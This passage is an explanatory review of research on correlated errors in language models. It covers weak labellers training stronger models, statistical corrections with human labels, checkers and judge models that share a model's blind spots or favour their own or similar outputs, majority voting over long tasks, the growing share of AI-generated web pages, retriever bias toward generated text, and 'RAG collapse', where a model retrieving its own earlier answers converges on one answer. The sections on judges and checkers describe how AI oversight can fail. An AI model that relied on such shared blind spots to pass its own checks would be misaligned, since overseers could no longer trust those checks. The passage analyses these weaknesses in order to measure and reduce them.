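But a model doesn't have to copy all of its teacher's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had small models label training data for larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than the 79.2% of the small models that labelled their data. Training on the true labels would have raised it to 86.3%. On test questions that the labelling model got wrong but a model trained on true labels got right, the larger models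 were right 71.9% of the time.

The students improved most on tasks where they and the labelling model tended to make different mistakes. The labels can't correct a mistake that both models make.

### Correcting the bias with human labels

If people label a random sample of the same documents, a researcher can measure the model's average error on that sample and subtract it from the model's estimate. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) show how to do this with valid confidence intervals and no assumptions about the model. Suppose people read 500 of the 10,000 posts and find 10 harmful ones (2.0%), while the filter flagged 34 of those 500 (6.8%). The filter overstates the share of harmful posts in this sample by 4.8 points. It flagged 6.7% of the remaining posts, so the corrected estimate is 1.9%.

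*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version, which in simplified notation is

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{rest}} + \left(\bar z_{\text{sample}} - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here z̄ is the average of the human labels, ḡ is the average of the model's labels, and λ sets how much weight the model's labels get. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, but its precision depends on λ. With λ at 1, as in the example, the filter's many false alarms add so much noise that the 500 human labels alone would give a more precise answer. At the best λ, about 0.25, the filter's labels improve precision about as much as 140 extra human labels would, and a more accurate filter would improve it more.

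Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), uses a related correction for regressions. If people label each document with a known probability π, the corrected value of a document that they label is, in the simplest case,

$$\tilde y = g + \frac{z - g}{\pi}$$

The other documents keep the model's label, g. With π at 5%, a harmless post that the filter flagged gets a value of 1 − 1/0.05, or −19. This value makes no sense as a label for one post, but the post represents 20, and the average over all documents is correct however biased the model is. The method needs accurate human labels and applies only to labels used as the outcome in a regression. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that such corrections work better when the researcher keeps the model's probability for every possible label, not just the most likely label, much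 as a pipeline benefits from passing on several hypotheses.

Baumann and colleagues tested corrections of this kind. Adding human labels without a correction still produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time. A method called confidence-driven inference, which also chooses which documents people should label, lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed real effects far more often than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, which was lower on average than any method that used a model.

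In theory, a well-chosen λ can't make an estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. In practice, researchers estimate the correction from the same few human labels, which may be why the correction didn't always help. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that expert labels on 5% to 10% of the documents are usually enough. But precision depends mainly on the number of human labels, not their share of the total. For example, 5% of 10,000 documents is 500 labels, while 5% of 600 is 30.

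### When a checker shares the mistake

Suppose 5% of a pipeline's outputs are wrong, and a checker whose mistakes are independent of the pipeline's misses 20% of those errors. Then 1% of all outputs are wrong and undetected. Now suppose half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares with the model that wrote the outputs. The checker misses all of that half, which is 2.5% of all outputs, and 20% of the other half, which is another 0.5%, so 3% of all outputs are wrong and undetected.

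More checkers barely help if they all have the same blind spot.

| Number of checkers | Errors left if all are independent | Errors left with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 2.52% |

The three gates in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, which all used the same matching rule, had this problem.

Each added checker also wrongly rejects some correct outputs. If 95% of outputs are correct and the first checker rejects 5% of those, it discards 4.75% of all outputs by mistake. Even an independent checker catches real errors in only 4% of all outputs.

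### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

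Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

The random baseline assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Even unrelated models would tend to pick the same well-written trick option, so some of the agreement may come from the questions. Mistakes in the answer key could add to it, because good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Trick options are still a real problem for a checker, but mistakes in the key aren't, because the models' answers were correct.

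Agreement on the same wrong option also doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question. Here accuracy gets in the way, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1% by chance alone. An older measure that Goel and colleagues build on removes this effect:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

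Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance, 82% in this case. If c<sub>obs</sub> is 91%, k is 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so one model fails on 55% of the questions that the other gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

This measure counts two different wrong answers as a match, although a checker that reached a different answer would notice the disagreement. Goel and colleagues' version counts only matching answers and uses the models' probabilities for each option. They applied it to 130 models and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Both studies used older models, but newer ones can still make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know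 Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The Colombian benchmark also included a vote among 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. But that figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because on questions with four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

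### Judges that favour similar answers

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that one model gives another. If a judge model would itself answer a question wrongly, it will mark the same wrong answer as right and the true answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

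In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine language models judged free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This result is a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

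Earlier research had focused on judges that assess their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good. The three models it tested could tell their own texts from others with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to change how well it recognised its own writing, its preference for that writing changed in proportion.

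Later papers questioned how much of this is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a strong model compared with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answer every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that many studies covered only a few models or used the same models as judges and contestants, so each judge assessed a different set of rivals. These objections weaken the evidence that models favour a text because they wrote it. They matter less for a fixed pipeline that uses one model to write and check a report, because even without favouring its own text, the model can miss an error if it shares the mistaken belief behind it.

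Comparing judges with each other can't reveal a bias they all share. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tried to correct judges that approve answers too readily by estimating each judge's error rates. Without human labels, the method's estimates of how often models were right were off by as much as 15.8%, worse than both the best single judge and the best way of combining several. Once people had labelled the outputs of at least two models, the method beat both.

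### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better against random slips than against shared mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, used separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. A program sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer to the next step. MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

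If one call is right with probability p and has only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

where k is the required lead. A call that goes wrong once in 1,000 times would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, a step fails only about once in a billion times, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. If calls go wrong once in 100 times, the chance drops to about a third, but raising the lead to four votes brings it back to 99%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes.

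However, voting makes errors more likely on any step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and there is one wrong alternative, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%, and a larger lead lowers it further. The right answer therefore has to be the most likely one at every step. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because the model may still favor a wrong answer on a few steps.

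The samples also have to fail on different steps. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. But its errors weren't fully independent in the whole puzzle, where one step needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies often came from confused reasoning. When the researchers included these replies, repairing their format where possible, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected by chance.

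Few real pipelines meet MAKER's other conditions. Its designers fixed the steps in advance and supplied the strategy. The position of the disks contained everything the next call needed, so no call had to read a long history that might include earlier mistakes. A program could also count votes by matching identical answers, which wouldn't work for a paragraph about returning tourists. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably over a very long task.

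*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of the general principle that splitting a task into small pieces and cross-checking each one can keep errors near zero. The paper's mathematical model doesn't cover debates between language models, because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. MAKER's votes avoid this problem because no call receives another's vote before producing its own.

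For tasks where errors are more alike, MAKER's designers suggest rewording the prompt or using different models. The measurements by Kim and Goel suggest that a second model may help less than hoped, especially if both models are among the best available. Neither remedy helps when the error is in the text every model reads, such as a smudged passenger total in the Tarn Ferries annual report. Adding up the company's monthly passenger counts, if it publishes them, would expose the mistake.

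## How generated pages enter search results and retrieved evidence

After the travel site publishes its model-written article about Tarn Ferries, the false growth figure reaches an assistant's answer only if a search engine indexes the page, a ranking program places it near the top for somebody's question, and the answering model uses it. Pages drop out at each step, so the number of generated pages online doesn't show how often models read one another's text. It is an even poorer measure of errors, because generated pages can be accurate and people also publish false ones.

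### How much of the web is generated

In 2022, Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The counts for 2026 are much lower, ranging from 10% to 50% because they cover different sets of pages.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They scored the text with Open Pangram, a detector whose scale runs from 0 for human writing to 1 for generated writing, and treated a score of at least 0.2 as a sign of AI authorship. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met that threshold. Many pages in a snapshot are older than ChatGPT, so the researchers also looked only at pages published since its release in November 2022, and 35% of those showed signs of AI authorship. But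 only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable publication date, and the Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that these pages aren't a random subset of the web.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the AI-written share of online articles at 49.9% for the first quarter of 2026. Graphite counted only English articles with a publication date and at least 100 words, and excluded home pages and product pages. It grouped the articles by quarter of publication, so an article from 2021 doesn't affect the 2026 figure, although it counts in every Common Crawl snapshot that still contains it.

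For recent pages, Graphite's and Pew's results are closer than they look. Graphite's share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If publishers put out the same number of articles every month, the average over the whole period would be roughly 38%, close to Pew's 35%.

Graphite sells search marketing, so it has a commercial stake in what people believe about generated articles. But its count averages three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors also caught nearly all of the articles Graphite generated to test them, though no one had edited those articles.

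### What detector errors do to the counts

Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged, and the errors discussed in the previous section can distort that share. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for these errors in a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages. They estimated the rate of false alarms by running the detectors on pages crawled before 2022, where nearly every flag must have been a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from those years and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. They used labelled test sets to estimate sensitivity, the share of generated text that a detector correctly flags.

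| Source | Pages counted | Share generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a July 2026 snapshot | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages in that snapshot published since ChatGPT | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% (mostly generated) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
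| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages among these | 33% |

The 10% and 33% figures both describe English pages in the summer of 2026, and both studies used Open Pangram. Detector error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages, as Pew's early snapshots suggest, and catches 72.5% of generated ones, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for English, correcting for both errors raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%.

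Counting only the longer pages accounts for more of the difference. Only 58% of the pages in the archive meet the 500-character requirement. If this also holds for English pages, and the shorter pages contain no generated text, then 33% of the longer pages is 19% of all pages. Visokay and colleagues also seem to have used a looser cutoff, since it flagged more of the early pages. A looser cutoff also catches more generated text, so the sensitivity at Pew's cutoff may be well below 72.5%, which would explain much of the remaining difference.

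All these figures may be too low if detectors miss text from newer models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) tested its classifier on sites built with nine models released in 2026. The classifier relies on Binoculars, one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, and it missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. In another test, a commercial detector correctly classified all 660 recent posts from an AI website builder and all 660 human pages, but running it on the whole web sample would have cost over 300 times as much.

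Visokay and colleagues found that the generated share of the web grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in the two years before January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share can keep growing even though Graphite's estimate of the generated share of new articles has levelled off. As long as half of new articles are generated and less than half of existing pages are, each month's additions raise the overall share.

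### From the archive to the search results

A page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't show that a search engine has indexed it or that anybody can find it. Visokay and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how easily people find generated pages. They sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The generated share was 11.6% for pages on the highest-scoring sites and 27.5% for pages on the lowest-scoring. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the highest-scoring sites, although these hold only 4% of the pages. Search engines have long used links to rank pages, so counting every page equally probably overstates how much generated text people find through search.

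Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles and classified the sites in the top 20 results. Their classifier combines detector scores from 15 pages per site, which makes it more reliable than judging a single page. In tests, it wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human sites as generated.

For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results led to a site whose text is mostly generated. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could collect enough suitable pages from only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that appeared. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% had mostly generated text.

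Graphite reports from a separate study that generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. This seems to contradict the finding above, but both could be right. If one result in 18 comes from a generated site, and these results are spread evenly over the queries, about 44% of top-ten lists will contain at least one. The studies also used different search engines, and He and Govindan asked only how-to questions.

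He and Govindan also conclude that Bing does little to push generated sites down, because their median rank was 12.0, compared with 11.0 for other sites. But they compared only sites that had reached the top 20. Bing could have kept most generated sites out of the top 20, and the ones that got in might still have had ranks like these.

Two-thirds of the mostly generated sites in the results had existed in some form before 2023. One was CGS.org, which belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in the 1990s and later carried generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Other sites may still link to an old address, which could help new text there rank well.

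### Whether ranking programs prefer generated text

Many retrieval systems use dense retrievers, which convert the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and rank the passages by how well their vectors match the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that dense retrievers rank generated passages above human ones with the same meaning, an effect they called source bias. They had the retrievers rank human-written passages alongside Llama 2 rewrites of those passages for the same queries.

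Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE ranked the right human-written passage first for 15.3% of queries and the right generated passage first for 24.7%.

One explanation for retrievers' bias toward generated text was that it is more predictable, and that retrievers score predictable text as more relevant. Xion and Nejdl dispute this and trace the bias to training. Before any training on labelled examples, the retriever Contriever favoured the human versions on both of their datasets, while other retrievers had mixed preferences. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with relevant passages marked, Contriever favoured the generated versions on both. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own encoders, it matched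 relevance about as often as would be expected by chance.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers that had learned mainly from relevance labels favoured generated text in all 70 retriever-dataset combinations, and significantly in 61 of them. Generated passages' share of the top five places, with higher places counting for more, ranged from about half to two-thirds. The other eight retrievers had no consistent preference.

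Huang and colleagues also propose that retrievers could learn this preference from the relevance labels. The passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to score passages with these features higher will also score generated text higher. However, the correlation between predictability and relevance scores for individual queries was only −0.02 to −0.03, so predictability can't be the main cue by itself. This fits Xion and Nejdl's negative result. The retrievers may have learned other features that the passages marked as relevant share with generated ones.

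If training causes the bias, developers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by balancing these features in the training examples and, separately, by removing the part of each passage's vector that reflected them. But when Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on generated passages, the retrievers became strongly biased toward such text. Developers who train retrievers on web text may therefore strengthen the bias as the web fills with generated pages.

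These experiments hold meaning constant to isolate the effect of style, but real pages also differ in content, age and links. The bias also depends on the type of retriever. He and Govindan cite work that found no such bias in term-based retrievers, which score a page by the query words it contains.

### The "Spiral of Silence" experiment

A preference for generated text could reinforce itself if models keep adding their answers to the collection they search. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Spiral of Silence*, using five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 200 questions from each of four datasets.

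At first, the collection held only human text. The models answered the questions from memory, and the researchers added those answers to the collection. In each later round, the models answered again with retrieved documents in their context. A program removed phrases that would reveal a model had written the new answers, and the researchers then added those answers to the collection too. The experiment ran for ten rounds.

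Adding the models' answers to the document collection often improved retrieval at first. Before the addition, BM25, a term-based retriever, found a document containing the right answer among its top five results for 62.5% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Afterward, it did so for 82.0%. But between the first and last rounds, this measure fell by an average of 21% on one dataset and 19% on another. On both, the average across all retrieval methods had hardly risen at the start, so retrieval ended up clearly worse than with human text alone.

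The accuracy of the final answers stayed about the same, possibly because the models' own answers displaced correct documents mainly on questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Chen and colleagues conclude that generated text pushed human-written text down the rankings, which could make search results more uniform and some accurate information unreachable.

Later answers in this experiment drew on earlier ones, so the loop was closed. Conditions were harsher than on the web because the experiment repeated the same questions every round and no person added, corrected or removed a page.

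### Twenty rounds of generated articles

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested newer models on 1,000 queries from MS MARCO. For each query, they collected ten pages from Google and had GPT-5-nano write 20 articles, each drawing on a random combination of those pages. They prompted the model to act as a search optimisation specialist and use distinctive keywords from the pages each article drew on. They then added one article per query to the pool in each of 20 rounds, until generated articles made up 20 of the 30 pages.

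In every round, BM25 or a language model ranked the pages in the pool, and GPT-5-nano answered the query from the top ten. Yu and colleagues measured the share of generated pages in the pool (pool contamination), in the top ten (exposure contamination), and among the pages the answer cited (citation contamination). GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer agreed with the dataset's reference answer.

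| Round | Ranker | Pool contamination | Exposure contamination | Citation contamination | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 0 | Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 5 | BM25 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 5 | Language model | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 10 | BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 10 | Language model | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
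| 20 | BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| 20 | Language model | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

Yu and colleagues call the outcome "deceptively healthy", because answers stay accurate while nearly all the evidence becomes synthetic. But most of the generated pages' final 80% share of the top ten follows from the make-up of the pool, since ten pages chosen at random would already be 67% generated on average. The rankers did favor generated pages. In round 20, each generated page had a 40% chance of reaching BM25's top ten, compared with 19% for each original. This difference may have little to do with source bias, because the generated pages contained keywords chosen to help them rank, and BM25 ranks pages by matching keywords. The answering model also cited generated pages more often than their share of the top ten would predict.

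The judge also found the right answer more often in the generated pages (66.8%) than in the originals (51.7%), perhaps because an article that combines several pages is more likely to include it. A ranker that placed correct pages higher would therefore also have ranked generated pages higher. The judge and the writer both came from the GPT-5 family, and judges tend to overrate their own company's models, but the judge had a reference answer, which should limit this bias.

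The better evidence barely affected the answers. If the rankers chose pages without regard to correctness, the share of correct pages in BM25's top ten would have risen from 52% to about 64%, yet answer accuracy dropped by half a point. The answering model may have known many of the answers already, or needed only one good page among the ten. Yu and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy without any pages. Stable accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence about questions a model can't answer from memory.

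GPT-5-nano also wrote every article in the experiment from the Google pages, never from earlier generated articles. The article added in round 20 was one step removed from those pages, just like the one added in round 1, so errors could not build up from one generation to the next. Testing for such a buildup would require writing each new article from the previous round's top ten results, which by round 10 would be mostly generated. The Google pages may not have been entirely human-written, because they came from a live search.

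The contamination rates also don't measure loss of variety. Twenty articles based on the same ten pages add no independent sources, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure how similar the articles were or how much detail they left out.

In a second scenario, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait without using the Google pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. These pages made up two-thirds of the pool. They filled 19% of BM25's top ten but less than 0.1% of the language model's, and the answers almost never cited them. The language model may have rejected the pages for their clickbait style rather than because it detected the false facts. It would not have that reason to reject the bank's report on Tarn Ferries, which is a sober text about a real company that contains a wrong number.

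## What happens when a system retrieves its own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested what happens when a model's answers become sources for its later ones, which the experiments by Yu and colleagues did not do. They had a model answer a question from web pages, turned its answers into articles, added the articles to the pages and asked the question again. A retrieved document that the answering model wrote from its own earlier answer is called a self-authored reference. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the search marketing company that also counts generated articles.

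### Three versions of the loop

The simulations used 1,019 questions. Most asked for a comparison, such as which restaurants in San Francisco are best. The rest asked for advice or explanation, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer because their answers should agree from the start.

Each simulation began with at least five web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question in January 2026. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from the same set of pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, following the instruction "Do not change the answer; just expand it into an online article". The three designs differ in what happens to the articles.

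| Design | What happens after a round | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all | New articles replace every page | 10 |
| Replace one | One new article replaces one original page | 20 |
| Search | One new article joins a growing pool, from which a search program picks the ten most relevant passages | 30 |

The original pages are all gone by round 10 in the replace-one design, but in the search design an original page can stay in use as long as it keeps ranking well.

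For comparison questions, Druck and Smith count a round as collapsed if all ten answers name the same things. For other questions, GPT-5.2 compares ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the round counts as collapsed if it labels every pair as paraphrases. The model's weights never change, so this "RAG collapse" is different from model collapse, which happens in training. As a control, Druck and Smith ran the loop without adding self-authored references. The answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling and didn't collapse.

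### How often the answers converged

| Design | Model | Comparison questions collapsed, first round → last | Other questions collapsed, first round → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace one | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace one | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
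| Search, larger runs | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

The larger search runs covered 742 comparison questions and 102 others. The 80% collapse rate slightly overstates the loop's effect, because some answers already agreed before any article entered the loop. Adding up the first-round percentages gives 126 such simulations, or 8%, so the loop raised the rate from 8% to 80%.

To save money, Druck and Smith stopped the larger runs early if every sampled pair of answers had been paraphrases for four rounds in a row. This could inflate the final rate, because a stopped run can't diverge again. However, the smaller search runs didn't use this rule and collapsed about as often, so the rule probably made little difference.

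One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In the first round, all ten of GPT-5.2's answers included Kai Cenat, five included xQc and two included Squeezie. By round 5 of the replace-one design, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, who had often appeared in the early answers, was in none.

When Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, different streamers remained on the final list each time. The final list therefore depends partly on which answers happened to become articles. Items that appeared in all ten of the first answers still dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. In one run on the best video games ever made, *Half-Life* went from all ten answers to none. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more things were somewhat less likely to collapse.

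### Why one page can be enough

Collapse began as soon as the first article replaced a page. In round 2 of the replace-one design, when only one page was self-authored, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when every page was self-authored.

Druck and Smith attribute this to how often the model cites its own articles. In that round, self-authored pages had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other generated pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. These rates seem to be each page's share of the citations in an answer, because they add up to about 100% for a set of eight or nine pages that includes one self-authored page.

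If one page has w times the influence of each of the others, its share of the total influence of n pages is

$$\text{share} = \frac{w}{w + n - 1}$$

If one of ten pages is the model's own answer and has a w of 4.5, roughly the ratio of the citation rates, that page has 4.5/13.5, or a third, of the total influence. If a second of the model's answers with the same weight replaces another page, the two together have 53%, more than the other eight pages combined. This calculation treats citations as a measure of influence, although a model can cite a page for something it would have written anyway.

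Quality explains only part of the advantage of self-authored pages. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and self-authored pages scored higher on most of them. The largest gap was 1.23 points, for answering the question directly. The two kinds of page were equally accurate, and the original pages were slightly more specific. Among the 193 pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, self-authored pages had a citation rate of 38.2%, 2.9 times the 13.3% rate for the others. In a regression that included all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while being generated by AI added nothing.

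Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own writing, as some studies of model judges have found. But a self-authored article also contains a complete answer to this exact question, which the same model compiled from the same pages, and the quality scores may not fully capture that advantage. The model can cite the article for nearly every sentence of the next answer, while a page about the most-watched streamers supports only a few. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model cites these articles for their content or their style, and they haven't tested whether articles by another model have the same effect.

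An older experiment suggests that they might. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 two conflicting passages of similar length, one from Wikipedia and one that a model had written for the question. The models favoured the generated passage even when another model had written it, though usually less strongly than when they had written it themselves. According to the paper, this was partly because the generated passages were more similar to the question and were complete, while the Wikipedia passages were excerpts of about 100 words that could start or stop in the middle of a thought.

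This fits another of Druck and Smith's observations, that collapse was less common when the search program cut pages into smaller pieces. It could also explain why ordinary generated pages had so little advantage in their simulations, since those pages weren't written from an answer to that exact question. If so, a page's influence depends partly on how closely it fits the question, and an article that another model wrote to answer the question could influence a model just as strongly.

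### What the simulations leave out

After the simulation starts, only the model's own articles enter the pool. A pool that starts with ten pages is about three-quarters self-authored after 30 rounds. On the live web, people and other models keep publishing too, and a real search index holds many more pages that compete for the top results. Druck and Smith chose not to simulate this because it would have required many more assumptions. They argue that generated text costs so little to produce that its share of the web will keep growing. But in their results, collapse comes from self-authored pages, and those could remain rare even if most of the web were generated.

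The instruction not to change the answer also favours collapse. A person who publishes a chatbot's list of restaurants might remove one that has closed or add a favourite, and either change would bring in information from outside the loop. Druck and Smith avoided some settings that would have made collapse look more common. In 68 preliminary experiments, answers converged faster when they put the raw answers back without turning them into articles, so they didn't use that method. They didn't try prompts meant to prevent collapse.

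They also don't claim to show that RAG collapse is happening on the live web. Their closest evidence is an estimate from the detector GPTZero that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 were AI-generated, as were 42.7% in June. Both figures include pages that GPTZero labelled as a mix of human and generated text. The January figure matches the citation rate for self-authored pages only by coincidence.

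Graphite had earlier reported that generated articles largely don't appear in ChatGPT. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Most are about comparing products, businesses and the like, a common target for search marketing. For the other questions, the generated share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. A detector also can't identify which of these pages, if any, someone made from ChatGPT's own answer to the same question. It would also miss an article that a person wrote around a chatbot's list, though such an article could have the same effect on later answers.

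Other possible remedies include removing near-duplicates from search results and instructing the model to give more varied answers. Druck and Smith didn't test these remedies, but they note that removing duplicates helps only if the web still contains different answers.

### Several models that share one pool

Using different models might keep the answers varied if the models learned from different data. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral that shared one pool of text. The pool started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies: seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote 40 one-sentence forecasts for Bitcoin. One forecast from each model then went into the pool. By the end, the models had written about 180 of the pool's 200 posts.

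The researchers turned the sentences into vectors and measured how far apart the models' average answers were. The combined distance fell from about 20 to about 5. At first, the Llama model expected the price to stay around $30,000, and the DeepSeek model mentioned PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla. By step 60, all three models wrote almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration, regulatory decisions and market volatility. The answers had lost detail as well as variety, but the final sentences were so general that little in them could be false. Wang and colleagues say the convergence is neither good nor bad in itself.

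Feedback may not account for all of the convergence. Each model read about ten posts at the start and about 100 by the end. When three models each read ten random posts, their answers differ partly because they have read different things, and this difference shrinks as the samples grow. A second run with a growing pool of human posts would show how much of the convergence comes from larger samples, but the study doesn't include one. It also tested only one question.

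The researchers also sketch a proof that a simpler system converges. In this system, each model is a set of weights π on the same fixed opinions, and it updates these weights from k posts at each step. The expected gap between models i and j after a step is

$$E\big[\pi_i(t+1) - \pi_j(t+1)\big] \approx \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\big[\pi_i(t) - \pi_j(t)\big]$$

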